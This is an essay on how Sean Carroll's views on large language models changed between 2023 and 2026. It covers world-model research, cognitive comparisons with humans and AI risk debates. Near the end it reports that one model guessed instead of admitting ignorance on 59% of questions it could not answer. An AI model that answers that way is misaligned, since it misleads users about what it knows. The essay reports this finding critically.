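OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months after Carroll's conversation with Marcus. A year later, on 27 November 2023, Carroll put out a solo Mindscape episode, *AI Thinks Different*. OpenAI had just fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman. There were also rumours that a project called Q* had brought the company close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Carroll meant AI with human-like capacities and tendencies. He called claims that AGI was close "completely wrong, extremely wrong, not just a little bit wrong".

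Carroll argued that large language models (LLMs) do not model the world as people do and have no feelings or motivations. He also argued that words like "intelligence" and "values" are misleading when applied to LLMs, and that it had turned out to be surprisingly easy to sound human without thinking like a human. He did not mean to belittle the technology, and expected its impact to fall somewhere between that of smartphones and that of electricity. He had taken an idea for his own philosophy course from a syllabus ChatGPT wrote, although the first reading it suggested did not exist. He said he was no expert on AI and would change his mind if someone showed him why he was wrong.

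### Questions nobody had asked before

A world model is an internal representation of how things in the world are. Carroll thought that LLMs lack one, mainly because they are trained to produce plausible text, not to model the world. If a network had developed a world model because that was the best way to produce plausible text, that would be "amazingly important and interesting", but he saw no evidence of it. He didn't count human-like answers as evidence, because LLMs are trained to give them. He thought the test had to be a question that nobody had written about, where the usual patterns of words would lead to a wrong answer.

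Carroll asked ChatGPT whether he would hurt himself by picking up a cast-iron skillet with his bare hands if he had used it yesterday to bake a pizza at 500 degrees Fahrenheit. ChatGPT replaced "yesterday" with "recently" in its answer and warned him of severe burns, even though the skillet had had a day to cool.

Carroll asked GPT-4, a stronger model, whether the product of two integers becomes more likely to be prime as the numbers grow. It replied that a prime was very unlikely and became even less likely with larger numbers. Carroll objected that the chance is always zero, though he admitted that he should have excluded 0 and 1. This omission matters more than he allowed, because the product is prime when one number is 1 and the other is prime. If both numbers are chosen at random from 1 to *N*, the chance of this is 2π(*N*)/*N*², where π(*N*) is the number of primes up to *N*. This is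 8% for *N* = 10 and 0.5% for *N* = 100, so GPT-4's first answer was defensible. But after correctly stating that the product of two integers above 1 cannot be prime, it wrongly concluded that such a product "will almost always result in a composite number", and more so for bigger integers.

The third test was a disguised version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget the first awakening. Each time she wakes, someone asks her how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Some philosophers say 1/2, because she has learned nothing new. Others say 1/3, because heads accounts for one of the three possible awakenings. ChatGPT recognised a lightly disguised version at once. Carroll then changed the number of awakenings to one for heads and three for tails, which would make the second group's answer 1/4, and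 added quantum mechanics and transporter machines. ChatGPT tried to answer but did not recognise the puzzle. Carroll called this "a tiny, tiny amount of evidence", which seems about right, because a person can solve a problem without knowing its name and he didn't say whether ChatGPT's answer was any good.

Carroll's favourite test was about chess. He asked GPT-4 who would generally win if the opposite edges of the board were joined, so that a piece could move off one side and onto the other. He came up with the test himself, turning the changed-rules argument he had put to Marcus in 2022 into an experiment.

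On such a board the eighth rank is next to the first, so White's king on e1 starts beside Black's queen on d8, king on e8 and bishop on f8. The queen, the bishop and the knight on g8 all give check. Capturing one of the three with another piece leaves two checks, and if the king takes the queen or the bishop, it is still next to Black's king. Under ordinary rules, then, White is checkmated before the first move. But Black's king is also in check, and chess does not allow a player to be in check on the opponent's turn, so one could also call the setup illegal. Carroll answered that White wins at once by taking Black's king, which works only if kings can be captured. Listeners pointed out both the checkmate and the illegal position in comments on the episode's page.

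GPT-4's answer mentioned none of this. It said that White might keep some first-move advantage and that the new board would change the middle game and endgame. The answer is bad on any reading of the question, because there would be no middle game. But Carroll also got the answer wrong under ordinary chess rules, and nobody would conclude that he cannot picture a chessboard. A wrong answer can come from having no model of the situation, from failing to use one, or from a slip in using it. The four examples, picked because they went wrong, show that these systems were unreliable on unfamiliar versions of familiar questions, but not which of the three causes was responsible.

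### What he took from Mitchell and Marcus

Carroll mentioned Mitchell and Marcus once, together, when he contrasted symbolic AI with neural networks, the "connectionist" approach. He said the connectionists had "soundly trounced" the other side in results. This clearly differed from the view of Marcus, who had told him that deep learning's most famous victories came from hybrid systems. Carroll allowed for "some symbiosis" and noted that GPT could already run a short Python program to check whether a number was prime.

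Carroll drew more on Mitchell's recent work. His show notes link to her essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, in which she considers whether LLMs reason abstractly or rely on memorised patterns, and to an experiment on GPT-4. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) used 480 ARC-style grid puzzles, thirty for each of sixteen concepts such as "inside and outside". GPT-4 had solved at most 25% in an earlier study with simpler prompts. Mitchell and her colleagues gave it detailed instructions, a worked example and three guesses, and it solved 33%. People, who also had three guesses, solved 91%.

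However, people had seen the puzzles as pictures, while GPT-4 had received rows of digits. To make the comparison fairer, Mitchell and her colleagues gave the 48 simplest puzzles as images to GPT-4V, a version that accepts images. It solved 25% at best, compared with 65–69% for GPT-4 on the text versions and 95% for people.

This is better evidence than Carroll's own questions because it covers hundreds of puzzles and people took the same test. It fits less well with his remark about trouncing. A symbolic program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations solved 52% of the 480 puzzles. Its designers had built it for this kind of puzzle, but it still beat the most capable LLM of the day by a wide margin.

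The gap in scores between LLMs and people closed within two years. Mitchell also co-wrote the follow-up, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). In it, OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the text puzzles on a single try, and people solved 73.0% from pictures. The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. One puzzle called for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the second smallest of the code numbers that appeared least often, which happened to give the right colour. In a run where o3 scored almost as well, about 27% of its correct answers relied on wrong or unintended rules, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain because the researchers could not classify about a fifth of the rules people gave.

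### Looking for a world model inside a network

Carroll's questions and Mitchell's puzzles both test a system by its answers. By November 2023, researchers had also examined the internal workings of such systems, and their findings go against Carroll's main premise.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on millions of games of Othello, in which each move traps a line of the opponent's discs and flips them to the mover's colour. The researchers gave the network only lists of moves, without the rules or a view of the board, and it had to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction broke the rules only 0.01% of the time. The rate was still only 0.02% when they removed from its training every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the network could not simply have memorised the games.

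They then trained "probes", small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Their best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network got about 26% wrong. Next, they altered the activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

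This evidence had a gap because only nonlinear probes worked well, and a nonlinear probe is powerful enough that it might have computed the board state itself, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) closed this gap in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that the network records discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white, so the label for a black disc changes every turn. Once they looked for those categories, simple linear probes could read the board, and adding or subtracting a fixed pattern of activity was enough to change the network's record of it.

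So researchers had shown before Carroll's episode that a network trained only to predict the next item can build a model of what underlies the sequence. His show notes list neither paper. He had also heard a milder example that spring from the philosopher Raphaël Millière, his guest on *Raphaël Millière on How Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. Millière told him that LLMs learn the grammatical structure of sentences purely from predicting words.

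Carroll could reply that Othello is a tiny world with fixed rules. He also described a world model as a set of statements, such as "space is three-dimensional", stored in "special knowledge centers". That sounds like symbolic AI. Almost no network could meet that description, and human brains probably could not either. The Othello results are relevant to his other description, of a model that a network forms implicitly because it helps the network produce answers.

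Later experiments complicated the picture. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed why legal moves alone prove little. In a game where two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 high, until every column is full, a program that picks columns at random, ignoring the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The researchers then trained networks on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. Nearly all the predicted turns were valid, but the street map implied by the routes contained impossible streets and flyovers, and the networks handled forced detours badly. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map.

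Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of one of these networks and found that it did have a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's location from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. When they replaced the pattern for one intersection with that of another, the network made the right move for the new location in 93% of 200 trials. The network made mistakes because it sometimes lost track of the taxi's location. On long rides with the destination still far off, which were rare in training, the signal for the current location weakened and the patterns for other intersections interfered with it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides that stayed on real streets from 91.5% to 97.3%.

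Carroll's chess question has the same problem as the detours, since failing an unusual task does not show that a system lacks a world model. But the network with the good map was trained on random wandering. Two others, trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, had poor maps, with only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections passing the same test. Whether prediction produces a world model seems to depend heavily on the training data.

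The result that best supports Carroll's argument resembles his own comparison with Kepler and Newton. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems outside its training data. They then gave it a few examples of gravitational forces and had it predict others. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The network's predicted forces did not follow this law, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network could predict orbits, as Kepler could, but it did not recover the law Newton used to explain them. A plausible interpretation is that training on prediction builds only as much of a model as the predictions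 need.

All of these are small networks in narrow domains. There is some evidence for full-sized LLMs, but less. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that Meta's Llama-2 encodes where places are and when events happened. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports signs that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead within a single line of text.

People disagree about what this evidence shows. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in his 2023 letter *Does AI Understand the World?* that Othello-GPT had persuaded him that LLMs understand the world to some extent. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) objects that the experiment shows only that the network uses a representation of a board for prediction, and that calling this a world model does not make it understanding. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell accepted that there was some evidence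 of world models in narrow domains but found no strong evidence of them in LLMs, whose abilities she said might come from large "bags of heuristics". Marcus argues in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* that LLMs cannot build adequate models and keep them up to date. That is easier to defend than Carroll's claim that LLMs have no world models, and closer to what the taxi experiments found.

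### Feelings and values

Carroll's second claim draws on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, another former guest. Living things must keep their internal state within limits, and feelings such as hunger, pain and boredom signal when something needs fixing. Natural selection produced these signals because they kept our ancestors alive. An LLM has nothing similar. If Carroll opened ChatGPT and typed nothing, it would not get annoyed, but a class of students kept waiting would. He said that programming it to sound annoyed after a few minutes would only be "fake motivation". He thought someone could in principle give machines bodies, let them die and have them pass on their traits, but nobody building LLMs was doing so.

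This is a real difference between LLMs and people, but it is less clear that it bears on intelligence. Carroll said that nobody could call a system generally intelligent until it had these features, but this partly follows from his definition of AGI as human-like in its tendencies as well as its capacities. He also moved quickly from saying that LLMs have no feelings to saying that they have no goals. It is useful to describe a chess program as trying to win, even though it never gets hungry. One listener replied to Carroll that evolution gave humans goals as a by-product of selecting for something else, and that training might do the same for an LLM.

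The third claim follows from the second. Carroll disliked the phrase "value alignment", the usual name for making AI systems want what people want. As a moral constructivist, he thinks people build moral rules by making their existing feelings and preferences more systematic. An LLM has no such preferences, and telling a machine to make paperclips does not give it any. "Values are not instructions you can't help but follow," he said. He did not object to the work itself, but wanted people to call it AI safety. His complaint resembles Mitchell's about "wishful mnemonics", though his reasons were philosophical and he did not mention hers.

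### How easy it was to sound human

Carroll thought the real discovery was that engineers had produced human-sounding text without reproducing human thought. He suggested two explanations. People might be simpler than they like to believe, so that a fairly short table of inputs and outputs would describe most of what they do. Or they might be complex but run mostly on autopilot, saving their full abilities for special occasions. In a 2019 conversation with Mitchell, he had already wondered whether people were more predictable than they thought.

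The second explanation would account for why it was hard, but not impossible, to find questions that exposed an LLM. It also led him to predict, tentatively, that LLMs might write most sports reports but never, "at any reasonable timescale", become good at the insights that cutting-edge research needs. "Or maybe they do, I don't know," he added.

Both explanations assume that the LLM is not doing what people do, which is the point in dispute. If predicting text well enough sometimes requires a model of what the text is about, LLMs may succeed partly because they have learned some of the same structure that people have.

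### Extinction and nearer dangers

Carroll had said he would not discuss existential risk, the risk of human extinction, but he did so briefly at the end. He had been fairly open to warnings about it in 2019, but in 2023 he gave three reasons not to worry much.

His first reason was that a tiny chance of extinction is not decisive, because there is also a tiny chance that AI will save us from nuclear war or a pandemic. That is a fair point about whether AI is good on balance, but a poor reason to neglect the danger. If AI adds a probability *p* of extinction and lowers the probability from other causes by *q*, work that reduces *p* without changing *q* is worth doing even when *q* is larger. Many people who worry about the danger also think *p* is not tiny.

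Carroll then rejected the idea of a "God-like intelligence" that nobody could control, arguing that intelligence, values and goals are the wrong terms for LLMs. But he had said at the start that he was talking only about LLMs and that very different kinds of AI would surely come, so his argument doesn't apply to the systems that people fear most. The fear also doesn't depend on machines having values in his sense, since the paperclip story describes a powerful system that inevitably follows a badly chosen instruction.

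Finally, he argued that careful regulation of present harms would take care of the larger ones. His list of present harms, much like one Mitchell had given him four years earlier, included misinformation and unreliable systems that help decide who gets parole, a job or health insurance. Practice at regulating AI would probably help. But regulators can learn from a wrong parole decision because they can see and correct it, and nobody would be left to do that after an extinction.

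Marcus and Mitchell took different public positions in 2023. In March, Marcus signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, he testified alongside Altman before a US Senate subcommittee and asked for safety reviews before wide release, like those for new drugs. In June, Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued at the Munk Debate in Toronto against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Marcus and Mitchell were both sceptical of what LLMs understood, but Marcus saw the models' unreliability as a reason to slow down. Carroll was closer to Mitchell on the risk of extinction.

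## How Carroll's view shifted between 2024 and 2026

In 2023 Carroll had seen no evidence that LLMs model the world. In 2024 and 2025 he called whether they do an open question. But in a February 2025 Ask Me Anything episode, he still held that LLMs made the kind of errors one would expect from systems that do not think as people do.

In the June 2025 episode, Carroll said that babies are constantly trying to work out a "causal map of reality" and that everyone carries such a model through life. He preferred this description to "common sense", the phrase that had recurred in his interviews with Mitchell and Marcus. He said common sense can mislead people, for example into thinking that the Sun goes around the Earth.

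The larger change came on 10 August 2026 with Mindscape episode 363, *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans are Cognitive Cousins*. Sripada is a professor of philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan. Carroll began by saying that LLMs clearly pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse so well that nobody can tell it from a person. Alan Turing had proposed calling such a machine a thinking one. Carroll counted himself among "the goalpost movers", because the same answers could come from human-like mechanisms or from "a kind of alien intelligence". He had leaned toward the alien explanation, and AI leaders who disagreed had never convinced him because they were experts in computing, not cognition.

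Carroll found Sripada, an expert in cognition, "very persuasive". He said the episode had shifted his credences, or degrees of belief, "in important ways", but didn't say by how much. He added that they would shift back if the evidence did.

### The strawberry and the car wash

Carroll had been most struck that LLMs made mistakes no human would make, such as miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". Sripada replied that an LLM receives text as tokens, which are often whole words, and rarely works with single letters. Someone who had only ever heard the word spoken might also misspell it. This is a good explanation of why a system that can discuss general relativity fails at spelling and counting letters.

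Carroll noticed that it does not explain another mistake. Suppose someone wants to have their car washed 500 feet away and asks whether to drive or walk. Carroll said LLMs answer "walk" because it is so close, although the car has to get there too. Sripada, who had not heard the question before, admitted that he had been about to say "walk" himself, and suggested that the models' foibles might be a little like ours.

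That reply is funny but poor evidence, since it concerns one person who nearly fell for a trick question. The car-wash question is also the better test of the two because, like Carroll's skillet question from 2023, it has a familiar form but the usual answer is wrong. To know whether the mistake is human-like, we would need to know how many people make it and how many of them notice it when they think again.

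Sripada answered more generally that counting human-like and unhuman-like behaviour will not settle much. He wanted to know whether the mechanisms were similar.

### Word lists and garden paths

Sripada did start with behaviour, but he chose memory effects that psychologists had documented long before LLMs existed and whose causes they partly understand. People who hear a list of words remember the first and last ones best. Recalling one word also tends to bring back its neighbours, especially the next one. Sripada said that LLMs show all of these effects with lists in their prompts.

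They also have trouble with some of the same sentences. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers take "raced" as the main verb and have to start again when they reach "fell". The sentence means that the horse someone raced past the barn fell. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. "A man that a woman that a child knows loves ran" is grammatical too, but most people lose track of who is doing what.

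Sripada's co-author Richard Lewis, a psychologist and linguist at Michigan, has looked inside the models. In the ungrammatical "The problem in the classrooms were solved", the subject is "problem", but the plural verb makes readers consider "classrooms" and slows them down. In a transformer, attention that would normally go to "problem" also spreads to "classrooms". Lewis measures the spread by its entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of attention each word gets. The entropy is 0 if one word gets all the attention and 1 if two words get half each. As Sutton reports in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, the models' memory-retrieval patterns predict how long readers' eyes stay on particular words, although nobody trained the models for that. This is stronger evidence than models and people making the same mistake, because it connects a measurement inside the model with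 the point where people struggle.

The likeness in list memory is less reliable, since a model can resemble people on one memory test and do the opposite on another. *CogBattery* (2026) gave people and language models the same psychological tests. Models recalled 13.5 of 16 words on the first attempt and people 7.2. People improved when they saw the list again, while the models did not. But the words stayed visible in the models' prompts, so their scores are little evidence about learning. *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) gave 39 LLMs conflicting information. Every model tended to keep the earlier information over the later, whereas in people new information usually disrupts the old.

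### A Stroop test for Gemma 2B

Sripada was most excited by the evidence on dual-process theory, which Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The theory distinguishes quick, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Psychologists often study the conflict between the two with the Stroop task, in which participants might see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink colour. People are more practised at reading than at naming colours, so "red" tends to come to mind first.

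Sripada's laboratory made a text version for Gemma 2B, a small Google model trained only to predict text, not to act as a chatbot. The prompt reads "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is", which the model habitually continues with "red". The researchers then put a rule before the prompt that swaps the colours, so the right answer becomes "blue".

As Sripada described the results, the model did worse when the rule opposed the habit and better when the two agreed. Its performance also depended on whether the previous trial had involved a conflict, as people's does. Extra training that strengthened the habit had the effects the theory predicts. A very long rule, which would burden a person too, hurt performance only when rule and habit conflicted. The researchers also traced the habit and the rule to pathways inside the network. Sripada gave Carroll no figures, but the laboratory's paper,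 *Conflict and Congruency Effects in Large Language Models*, came out the next day.

Much of this pattern would appear in any system that combines a rule with a habit. Suppose the rule adds *r* to the score of the right answer and the habit adds *h* to the score of the practised one. The right answer then leads by *r* + *h* when the two answers are the same and by *r* − *h* when they differ. If a lead of *d* gives the right answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), then *r* = 3 and *h* = 1 give 98% correct without conflict and 88% with it. Weakening the rule to *r* = 1.5 lowers these to 92% and 62%, so accuracy falls far more on conflict trials even though nothing about the system is especially human.

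The pathways and the influence of the previous trial are stronger evidence, because simple addition does not produce them. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) found behaviour consistent with the previous-trial effect in 12 of 13 models that read images. Disabling a group of internal features in one model caused many more errors on conflict trials but hardly any more on other trials.

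What a model has learned also competes with what the prompt says in tasks other than the Stroop task. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) found that people, small transformers and LLMs all reasoned better when the information they were given agreed with what they had already learned.

But LLMs are much worse than people at resisting the habit. On the Stroop test in *CogBattery*, conflict lowered people's accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5% and the models' from 92.6% to 55.5%. The models answered with the word itself on 38% of conflict trials, compared with 4% for people, although the difference was smaller for larger models. A 2026 PNAS Nexus study by Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan found something similar with pictures of coloured words. Its models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, according to Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*,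 and newer ones have since replaced them. heise's *Stroop effect* reports that when words and colours did not match, the models named about 60% of the colours correctly in a list of ten and under 20% in a list of forty. People stay accurate through long lists. Slow thinking is supposed to hold habits in check, so this is a large difference in the ability that Sripada compares.

Results from Gemma 2B also may not apply to chatbots. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, studied how 15 models and a group of people respond to repeated words. Repetition automatically helped models trained only on prediction. In chatbot versions, this benefit faded with distance, and in the larger ones repetition hindered processing. People were in between. The later training had changed the kind of processing that Sripada's comparison is about.

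### Learning from the prompt

Sripada compares fast thinking to what a model has stored in its weights, such as the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. He compares slow thinking to two things a model does after training has ended and its weights are fixed. One is in-context learning, which means picking up a new pattern from the prompt. A model that reads "Marie Curie is" might continue with her discovery of radium. If the prompt first says that Albert Einstein is German and Mahatma Gandhi is Indian, it gives her nationality instead. (The researchers who devised the example expected "French", though Carroll and Sripada both knew that she was born in Poland.)

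One explanation is that the model does something like Bayesian inference about which task it faces. Suppose it starts with odds of 9 to 1 against the task being "give the nationality", and a nationality is 20 times more likely to appear if that is the task than if it is not. Two examples multiply the odds by 400, to 400 to 9 in favour, or about 98%. Other researchers think the network's activity carries out something more like a learning algorithm. Sripada said that Lewis calls in-context learning "the greatest discovery in the history of cognitive science". That is extravagant, but there is a sensible reason for the enthusiasm, since psychologists have no step-by-step theory of how people grasp an unfamiliar pattern at once, and they can now take apart a machine that does it.

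The other form of slow thinking is writing out intermediate steps, which Sripada illustrated with a problem from Mitchell. Julia has two sisters. How many sisters does her brother Martin have? A model that responds immediately is likely to answer two, but one that reasons in writing can work out that Martin's sisters include Julia, so he has three.

### Transformers as production systems

Sripada's next comparison was to a production system, which Carroll had not heard of. This is a model of computation with a memory that holds the current state and a large set of if-then rules that act on it. A robot making tea might have the rules "if the kettle is empty, fill it" and "if the water is cold, boil it". It has no fixed list of steps, so it can cope if somebody drops ice cubes into the kettle. Allen Newell, John Anderson and other cognitive scientists modelled the mind this way, with working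 memory as the state and long-term memory as the store of rules.

A transformer also has a running state, called the residual stream. Each layer adds a small amendment to it and passes the rest on:

new state = old state + *f*(old state)

Attention determines part of the amendment. Each word has a "query", and every earlier word has a "key" and a "value". The better an earlier word's key matches the query, the more of that word's value the model adds. Sripada reads this as an if-then rule that applies by degree: to the extent that the key matches, add the value. The other main part of each layer has the same form, with stored features in place of keys.

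*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) exactly translates programs for a simple production system into transformer weights. So a transformer can run such a system, but this does not show that training produces one.

Carroll suggested that LLMs had reinvented human strategies just by predicting the next word. Sripada corrected him. Engineers designed the residual stream because very deep networks had been hard to train without it, and they were not copying Newell or Anderson. The comparison to production systems is also less informative than it seems, since these systems can compute anything that any computer can, and two of them might have entirely different rules.

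Sripada expects similar rules because of an argument by the neuroscientist Dan Yamins and the philosopher Rosa Cao. They argue that hard problems, unlike easy ones, have few solutions, so systems that master them should end up alike. Sripada added that a shared architecture would narrow the options further. He called all this speculative, but it fits his reading of the brain-imaging literature, which is that more capable models tend to match human brain activity better.

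He also raised what he called "an embarrassment for my position". A child may need about 100 million words to become fluent, while an LLM needs 100 to 300 billion, at least a thousand times as many. He replied that two minds can learn in different ways and still end up organized the same way, and that a small change in design might close much of the gap. Lappin (2026) is less hopeful, finding in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that LLMs tend to handle language differently from people and mostly learn reasoning tasks less efficiently.

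### What Carroll did not concede

Carroll said at the start that a good case for LLMs having human-like cognition was not a case for their being conscious or "responsible moral agents". Later in the conversation, Sripada went further. He argued that if an LLM's internal states do the same jobs as ours, any theory that explains consciousness by function rather than material makes a conscious LLM more plausible. He added that moral standing may not depend on feeling, since some philosophers base it on responding to reasons or pursuing goals.

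Carroll answered by citing the view of the neuroscientist Anil Seth, another former guest, that metabolism and other bodily processes may be essential to consciousness. He said this was close to his own view. Sripada admitted that he was "flailing" on the question and went back and forth.

Carroll's reply fits his 2023 argument that LLMs lack feelings because they have no body to regulate. Sripada's experiments don't address that argument. They also provide little evidence about world models, since a system might read a garden-path sentence as people do and still understand horses and barns poorly. Carroll had changed his view of how LLMs process information, which was only one part of what he had argued in 2023.

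### Mitchell's alien intelligence

A few weeks earlier, Mitchell had taken the opposite view. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a Quanta Magazine podcast interview with the mathematician Steven Strogatz, she described AI as an "alien" kind of intelligence that learns and reasons very differently from people. She admitted that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human text and images could get this far.

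She proposes six principles for testing such systems. Researchers should watch for their tendency to see human qualities in anything that speaks fluently, and doubt their hypotheses and run control experiments. They should vary the test items, look inside the system, distinguish what it does on a test from what it can do, and study its failures and their own negative results.

Mitchell compares this to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when it could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer, because it had been reading people's faces. Mitchell described a modern equivalent, an AI system that answered questions about scientific diagrams and could still answer them when researchers removed the diagrams.

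Sripada's work follows some of these principles well. His laboratory looked inside the model and changed the conditions to see what would happen. The work is more open to criticism on controls, because a simpler system might show the same interference, and on failures, because he treated the car-wash mistake mostly as a joke. Both he and Mitchell hope the matter will be settled by mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity does, although Mitchell doesn't think anyone has yet found quite the right way to do it.

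### How the guests' claims have fared

Mitchell told Carroll in 2019 that no machine had the concepts to do science in a meaningful way. If mathematics counts as science, that is no longer true. In October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. In December Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample. These results are also strong evidence against Carroll's tentative 2023 prediction about cutting-edge research.

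Mitchell's tone had already changed by July. Strogatz reminded her of the Atari program that failed when the paddle was shifted, and asked whether machines still failed to transfer their abilities. She said she no longer knew how to apply the term "transfer" to a model "trained on everything". An AI had recently solved the unit distance problem, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, by joining two areas of mathematics in a new way. Mitchell called that creative. She wanted to know how many wrong approaches the model had tried first, and compared the model to a program by Doug Lenat that produced hundreds of combinations of ideas, mostly junk, for a person to sort through. The comparison is weaker for a system that can also produce a correct proof.

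Mitchell does not infer from AI's success in mathematics that other fields will follow. Mathematics is well defined and its answers can be checked, so she wonders whether success there will turn out like Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which did not lead to much elsewhere. She also recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training as radiologists, yet ten years later there is a shortage. She argued that reading scans is only one task, and that a job is more than a series of tasks. Her own recent work suggests that chatbots' understanding can be similarly patchy, because those that write a coherent short story often fail in odd ways when asked about it.

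Some evidence still supports Marcus's complaint that language models state falsehoods fluently. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, guessed instead of admitting that it did not know on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. But a few weeks earlier the firm had found a rate of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Marcus had blamed the way such models represent the world, but the gap between these two suggests that much depends on how companies train them.

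His older complaint, that networks do not apply rules to every case, has some new support too. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports on a network that learned rules for combining colour words. It generalised a rule correctly with some colours but not others, and did worse when yellow was the colour missing from its examples. Marcus described this kind of failure in the 1990s, though the new result comes from one network on an artificial task.

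It is harder to say whether the mathematical results support his argument for hybrid systems. If tree search made AlphaGo a hybrid, as he held, then so is a language model that runs programs or uses a proof checker while it works. The case is weaker when the checker only verifies a finished proof. For the invariant subspace problem, Claude found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version then passed the proof checkers. The symbolic software made the result more trustworthy but did not help find it.
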